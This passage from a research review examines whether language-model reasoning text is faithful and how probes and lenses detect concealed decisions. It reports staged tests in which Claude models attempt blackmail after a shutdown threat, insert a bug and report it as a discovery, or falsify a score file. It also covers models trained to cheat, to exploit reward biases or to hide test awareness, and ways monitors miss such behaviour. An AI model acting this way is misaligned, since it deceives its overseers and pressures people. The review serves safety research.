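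PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, was an exception, as replacing a "confabulated" step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Evidently, the model can still depend on an intermediate result when the reading for the final answer is flat.

In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini planted wrong arithmetic, reversed logic and swapped facts in the written reasoning of eleven leading models, and also deleted steps. In about a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Saffarini concludes that the written reasoning did not produce the answer in these trials. The model may instead have noticed the error and silently corrected it, in which case it did use the text. Planting an error that the model cannot detect, such as a changed value for a fact given only in the reasoning, would distinguish between these explanations.

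Editing the reasoning text does not show how its information reaches the answer. To study this, *Bypassing the Rationale* uses activation patching, replacing the hidden states at the reasoning tokens layer by layer and comparing the loss of performance with the loss from matched control patches. A large difference would show that the answer depends on what the model stored at those tokens. The answer may still not depend on the words themselves, because the hidden states can also carry information that the model computed without writing it down, as DeepSeek V3 did at its rows of dots.

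### Whether the text misreports the reasoning

Reasoning text can be unnecessary for reaching the answer without being false. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", it wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start. The text leaves out how strongly the model already favoured one option, but the model may still have been really checking the others.

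In a larger test, the researchers counted how often DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden insight across 522 responses. It did so in 2.0% of steps in the 215 responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in the others. Written doubt is therefore partly informative, but the 2.0% rate is too high to support the paper's statement that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the internal preference shifts. The doubt also sometimes came before a shift in the probe's reading and sometimes after it.

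An example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* shows a clearer contradiction. Llama 3.1 8B worked through a physics problem and arrived at a speed of 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58. Yet the lens gave B, the correct option, a probability of at least 0.89 at every step. The researchers take this to mean that the model in some sense knew the answer while its visible reasoning computed a different one. But a habit of favouring the letter B would produce the same reading. Moving the correct option to another letter would show which explanation is right.

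To show that an explanation is false, it helps to know the real cause of the answer. Cox and colleagues supplied a cause by adding their probe's direction to the model's states throughout the response. This changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than adding random directions of the same size did. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, but after the edit it accepted the sentence and wrote that Messi is a basketball player.

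A language model acting as a judge then checked the altered responses for false premises and for conclusions that did not follow. In a sample of 200, it found both faults in 108, only false premises in 47, only a faulty conclusion in 40 and neither in 5. The large share with both faults suggests that the edits often damaged the reasoning in general. The same edits had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before it answers, even on anachronisms, where its early answers were easy to read.

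A false premise doesn't necessarily mean the model misreported its reasoning. The edit may have made the model write that Messi plays basketball, and that sentence may then have led it to the wrong answer. The text would then accurately show how the model reached its answer, even though the claim about Messi is false. Responses with true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow are harder to explain this way. But the edit continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly at that point. Stopping the edit just before the final answer would show whether its earlier effects were enough to change the answer.

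## Detecting concealed decisions and monitoring models in use

Most of the decisions described so far ended in a written answer, so researchers could check their readings against the text. Monitoring a model also involves looking for decisions that don't appear in the text, such as a decision to invent data or to behave well because it detects a possible test. Readings of these decisions are much harder to verify because there is no written answer to check them against.

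### Unspoken words in safety audits

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues audited Anthropic's models with the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to say. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as staged.

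Other cases came from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before its text contained any word related to deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readings as the model typed the false values.

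The file edit was already visible in the model's actions, so the lens added only a possible motive. The word "manipulation" could also be a description of what the model was doing, so Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes too far in describing this reading as revealing the model's intentions. The researchers also chose these cases by hand. To estimate the false alarm rate, they would need to count how often such words appear in honest work too, for example when a user asks for made-up data to test a program.

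Some of these words have innocent causes. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly when Claude was playing a character at a user's request. A monitor that treated "fictional" as a sign of suspicion would raise false alarms during ordinary role-play.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment to look for an objection that the model did not voice. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices, and then made its reply begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readings just after the forced choice, and much more weakly when the reply began with the preferred option or with a factual error. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, so its text gave little sign of the conflict.

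### Removing the suspicion of a test

To test whether the suspicion affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail scenario, the researchers removed the lens directions for about 30 words, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at every token position in the layers where the lens gives informative readings. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| Result | Unchanged model | After removing the directions |
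|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs. But the 13 attempts suggest that its good behaviour in the unchanged runs depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

An invited reviewer objected that the edit may have worked by changing what the model wrote. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake". Once the reasoning no longer mentions a test, the model continues from different text, which could lead to blackmail even if the model's internal representation of "fake" had no direct effect.

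The unchanged runs provide a partial check. None of the roughly 52 unchanged runs that never mentioned a test led to blackmail. After the edit, 13 of about 175 such runs did, or 7.4%. At that rate, 52 runs should produce about four attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2% if the runs were independent. So the missing words probably do not explain the whole effect. But the comparison is weak because the runs come from only six prompts, and the unchanged runs that did not mention a test may be those where the ethical question was easiest for the model.

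A better control would block the same words from the written text while leaving the internal states unchanged. If blackmail remained at zero, the internal change would be the more likely cause. Removing the directions for 30 unrelated words would also show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Audits of ordinary models rarely have a known answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave.

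The first model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its training began with synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, continued with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and ended with safety training that only partly removed the problem. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, made each reply begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens's top ten. These words appeared often for the misbehaving model and almost never for a comparison model.

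They were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before the model had practised cheating. The lens may therefore have detected a topic the documents had made prominent, rather than a plan to cheat on the current request. Training a model on the same number of documents that describe and condemn cheating would help separate these explanations. The signal was also weaker in replies that the model began in its own way.

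The second model had learned to favour responses that it believed would exploit biases in the system scoring it, and to hide this aim from users. For example, it tended to add chocolate to recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 words even when the model was asked "What is 17 times 23?" The lens found neither word in a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither in the misbehaving model.

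Both results suggest that the Jacobian lens is useful for deciding what to investigate. They are weaker evidence that it can find an unknown aim, because the researchers knew which words to count. Heavy training on a narrow subject may also leave a stronger trace than an aim acquired during ordinary training.

### Turning readings into a score

A monitor needs a number that it can compare with a threshold. For suspicion of a test, Gurnee and colleagues used the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar":

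$$s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{w \in E}\log p_\ell(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w \in C}\log p_\ell(w)\right].$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers read, $E$ contains the two test-related words, and $C$ contains the other 100. If $E$ averages −6 and $C$ averages −9, the score is 3.

The researchers compared this score with natural-language autoencoders, which turn a state into a written description. A second model read these descriptions and flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6's audit transcripts as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. This AUROC measures agreement between the two methods, and both could be wrong about the same positions.

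Two other checks do not depend on that agreement. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of prompts, clearly on eight. But when the researchers compared 16 evaluations with real use at Anthropic, only ten scored above ordinary Claude conversations and 12 above programming sessions. Neither a high nor a low score therefore reliably shows whether a conversation is a test.

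### A test with known answers

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers when they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to leave the sign and most remarks about tests out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign in the answer provides a label for each prompt, so researchers could read the model's internal states before it answered and compare them with that label.

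The sign's frequency depended on what the model was told in the prompt about being evaluated. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the model was told it was being evaluated. When the model was told it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark in that comparison.

The team compared three kinds of reader: lens scores, linear probes and an activation oracle. The team built all three on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the sign meant. The oracle is a copy of that model trained to answer questions about a state it receives as input. The table gives each reader's median AUROC over four benchmarks. The last column is a strict baseline for the probes, the 95th percentile of scores from 12 directions unrelated to evaluation.

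| Reading point | Best lens score | Anthropic's lens score | Best probe | Activation oracle | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the reasoning | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Halfway through | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
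| End of the reasoning | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The columns for the best lens score, the best probe and the oracle each give results for the version that did best just before the reasoning. Even at that point, the probe scored below the baseline for unrelated directions. The lens score of 0.72 is probably too high, because the researchers chose it from 22 versions using the same benchmarks. During the reasoning, every reader scored close to chance.

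The two lens scores probably differ because they use different words. Anthropic's score uses "fictional" and "simulation", which suit a staged story. The better score compares a longer list, including "exam", "benchmark" and "score", with words such as "customer" and "production". The new model mostly adds its sign to questions that look like exam questions. It used the sign in only 0.2% of answers in a set of staged office scenarios that includes blackmail, so we can't use it to judge how well the lens works on the scenario in Anthropic's audit.

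Reading one position at a time may also have limited the results. Boppana and colleagues could predict DeepSeek-R1's coming answer well only by combining the states of many tokens, and a suspicion that a model forms while reading a long prompt could likewise be readable only from many tokens together. Alternatively, this model may not keep the information in a readable form during its reasoning and instead work it out again when it begins its answer. Patching the states at the end of the prompt and seeing whether the sign still appears would help distinguish the two.

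### Recognising danger and acting on it

Even a correct reading may not predict what a model will do. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measured whether models recognise dangerous requests before replying. At the last position of each prompt, they counted how many of the Jacobian lens's top 100 tokens at every layer were on a list of 170 safety words. The recognition score is the AUROC of this count for distinguishing 313 dangerous prompts from 320 harmless ones that contained alarming vocabulary.

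They also tested how the score changes with quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Separately, they used an automated grader to measure how often the models gave harmful replies to the dangerous prompts.

| Model | Recognition, 16-bit | Recognition, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
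| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Four models have nearly the same recognition score, but their rates of harmful replies range from 2.2% to 34.5%. Part of this range may come from the grader. The model with extra safety training usually points out that a request is illegal and then offers an alternative, and the grader may count this longer reply as harmful. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model recognises most dangerous prompts and still gives harmful replies to a fifth of them.

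The quantisation results give little reason to use the score as an early warning. Storing weights in 8 bits changed recognition by at most 0.011. With 4 bits, recognition fell most in Qwen3-1.7B, but that model's rate of harmful replies also fell slightly. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude from a second word count that greater willingness to comply is the main weakness of quantised models. Their behavioural results do not support this, since no model gave harmful replies more often at 4 bits than at 16.

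The low score for the model with refusal removed has more than one possible explanation. The safety list includes words about refusing as well as words about risk and illegality, so a model that recognised the danger but no longer prepared to refuse would score lower. Counting the two groups of words separately would show whether the model had stopped recognising danger. The dangerous and harmless prompts also come from different collections, so a classifier that read only the prompts would be a useful comparison.

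### What the output scores already reveal

Internal monitoring is worth doing only if it finds something that the output does not show. The output includes the logits as well as the words a user sees. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the logits reveal.

They showed images to three models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to recover other details of the image from different sources. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The last column gives the average error in estimating the number of background objects, which no question covered.

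| What the probe reads | Colour of the object | Shape of the object | Error in background count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Logits for "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |
| As many leading logits as the model has layers | 84% | 87% | 1.51 |
| Twice as many leading logits | 85% | 98% | 1.27 |
| Only the top 20 logits of each reply | 48% | 64% | 1.55 |
| Tuned-lens readings of "Yes" and "No" at every layer | 62% | 93% | 1.13 |
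| States at the best layer | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |

A few dozen output scores (logits) recovered the colour almost as well as the internal states did. This is plausible because each logit is a different weighted sum of the numbers in the final state, so 36 logits provide 36 measurements of that state. The internal states were still clearly better for background objects.

The row for the top 20 logits imitates what some commercial services show their users, so an outside auditor without access to a model's internal states could still recover some unstated information. In a separate test of data needs, the probes beat chance after about 100 questions and improved little after about 5,000.

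These results concern simple facts about images and the first word of a reply. A plan formed in the middle of a long task could be harder to detect from the next token's scores. Still, a study that detects a concealed decision from internal states should also train one classifier on the output scores and another on the text. This comparison matters because the model's final probabilities in Rana's study identified near misses about as well as his internal reading did.

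### Running a monitor on every request

Probes and lenses can run during normal use because they read numbers that the model has already computed. A linear probe on one state of Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 multiplications, while the model needs about 8 billion for each token.

The cost of a lens depends on how many words it scores. Applying the Jacobian lens's matrix at one layer takes

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 \approx 17 \text{ million}$$

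multiplications, or about 0.2% of the model's own work. Scoring the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens takes another 525 million, or roughly 7%. Doing both at all 32 layers would take more than twice as much work as running the model. A monitor that follows only 50 words can compute their directions in advance. It then needs about 6.6 million multiplications for all the layers together, less than 0.1% of the model's work, plus a small amount for rescaling.

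Storing directions for a few words also takes much less memory than storing the full lens matrices. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 80 layers and states of 8,192 numbers, a full set of matrices takes about 11 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model. Directions for 50 words take about 66 megabytes. These figures are estimated from the models' dimensions, and the actual delay also depends on how the software moves data between processors.

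Prosvirnin and colleagues point out that reading the end of the prompt requires one pass through the model and no generated text, so a service could check a request before the reply begins. Detecting concealed decisions that form later, such as the decision to invent a software bug, would require readings throughout the reply.

Activation patching is better suited to investigating a case afterwards, because it needs extra runs and matched prompts. A user's request does not come with a matching prompt, so someone has to write one, decide which answer to measure and run controls. This work makes sense for a few serious alarms, but not for every request.

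### When nearly every alarm is false

A monitor that seems accurate in a test can still be wrong most of the time in use, because bad cases are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 involves the behaviour of interest, and the monitor catches 90% of those cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million requests:

- 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.
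- Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 0.9%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of bad cases, $r$ the share of them that the monitor catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)} .$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct. Catching all 100 bad cases instead of 90 would raise the share of correct alarms only from 0.9% to 1%.

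An AUROC does not show what share of alarms would be correct at a given threshold. Anthropic's score for suspicion of a test has an AUROC of 0.853, with 198 flagged positions in about 94,000. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of unflagged positions would catch only about 20% of the flagged ones. There would be about 40 correct alarms and 940 false ones, so about 4% of alarms would be correct. The real distributions may differ, but this is a reason to report the share of cases caught at a very low false-alarm rate.

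A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another method examines the 10,089 alarms in the first example, and also catches 90% of bad cases with 1% false alarms. If the two methods' errors are independent, the second would keep 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% would be correct. The same role-play would probably mislead two lens scores based on similar words, so a model that reads the full conversation would make a better second check. The computation would be manageable because the model would read only about 1% of requests.

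### New inputs, unnamed decisions and suspected tests

The false-alarm rate can also change with the type of request. Donnelly and colleagues found that one probe, built from 16 pairs of prompts about testing and real use, had an AUROC of 0.93 on a set of reasoning problems and 0.48 on real conversations. The high figure may have little to do with evaluation, since the opening word of each reasoning problem predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.97. A threshold set on such problems would be useless for conversations. Monitors therefore need separate tests on chats, programming sessions, long documents and any other input they will process, with comparison cases from the same source.

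Decisions that no single word describes are particularly hard to detect with lenses, because lenses list only single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues gave lens readings to an AI agent and asked it to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six transcripts. In one transcript, the user asked for a random odd number after showing the model a rule that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 42. The agent saw words such as "reward" and "contestant" but could not tell from them whether the model knew it had met a hidden goal or suspected a test. It scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript, compared with 10 when it was given written descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder.

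The two tools gave similar scores on four of the six transcripts, but the comparison favours the autoencoder because the correct answers came from a study that used it. When researchers can define a decision in advance, a probe avoids the naming problem by learning a direction from examples, though it needs examples that resemble the real cases.

Such examples are hard to obtain when models suspect that they are being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone counting only unprompted mentions would wrongly conclude that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

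A probe used to monitor for blackmail can learn to detect staged scenarios instead if every example of blackmail in its training data is staged and every harmless example comes from real use. It would do well in testing but miss real blackmail, which lacks the signs of staging. Including staged scenarios in which the model behaves well would make this shortcut less useful. Researchers can also rewrite the test scenarios to look more realistic and run the probe again. If its accuracy falls, it was probably relying on signs of staging.
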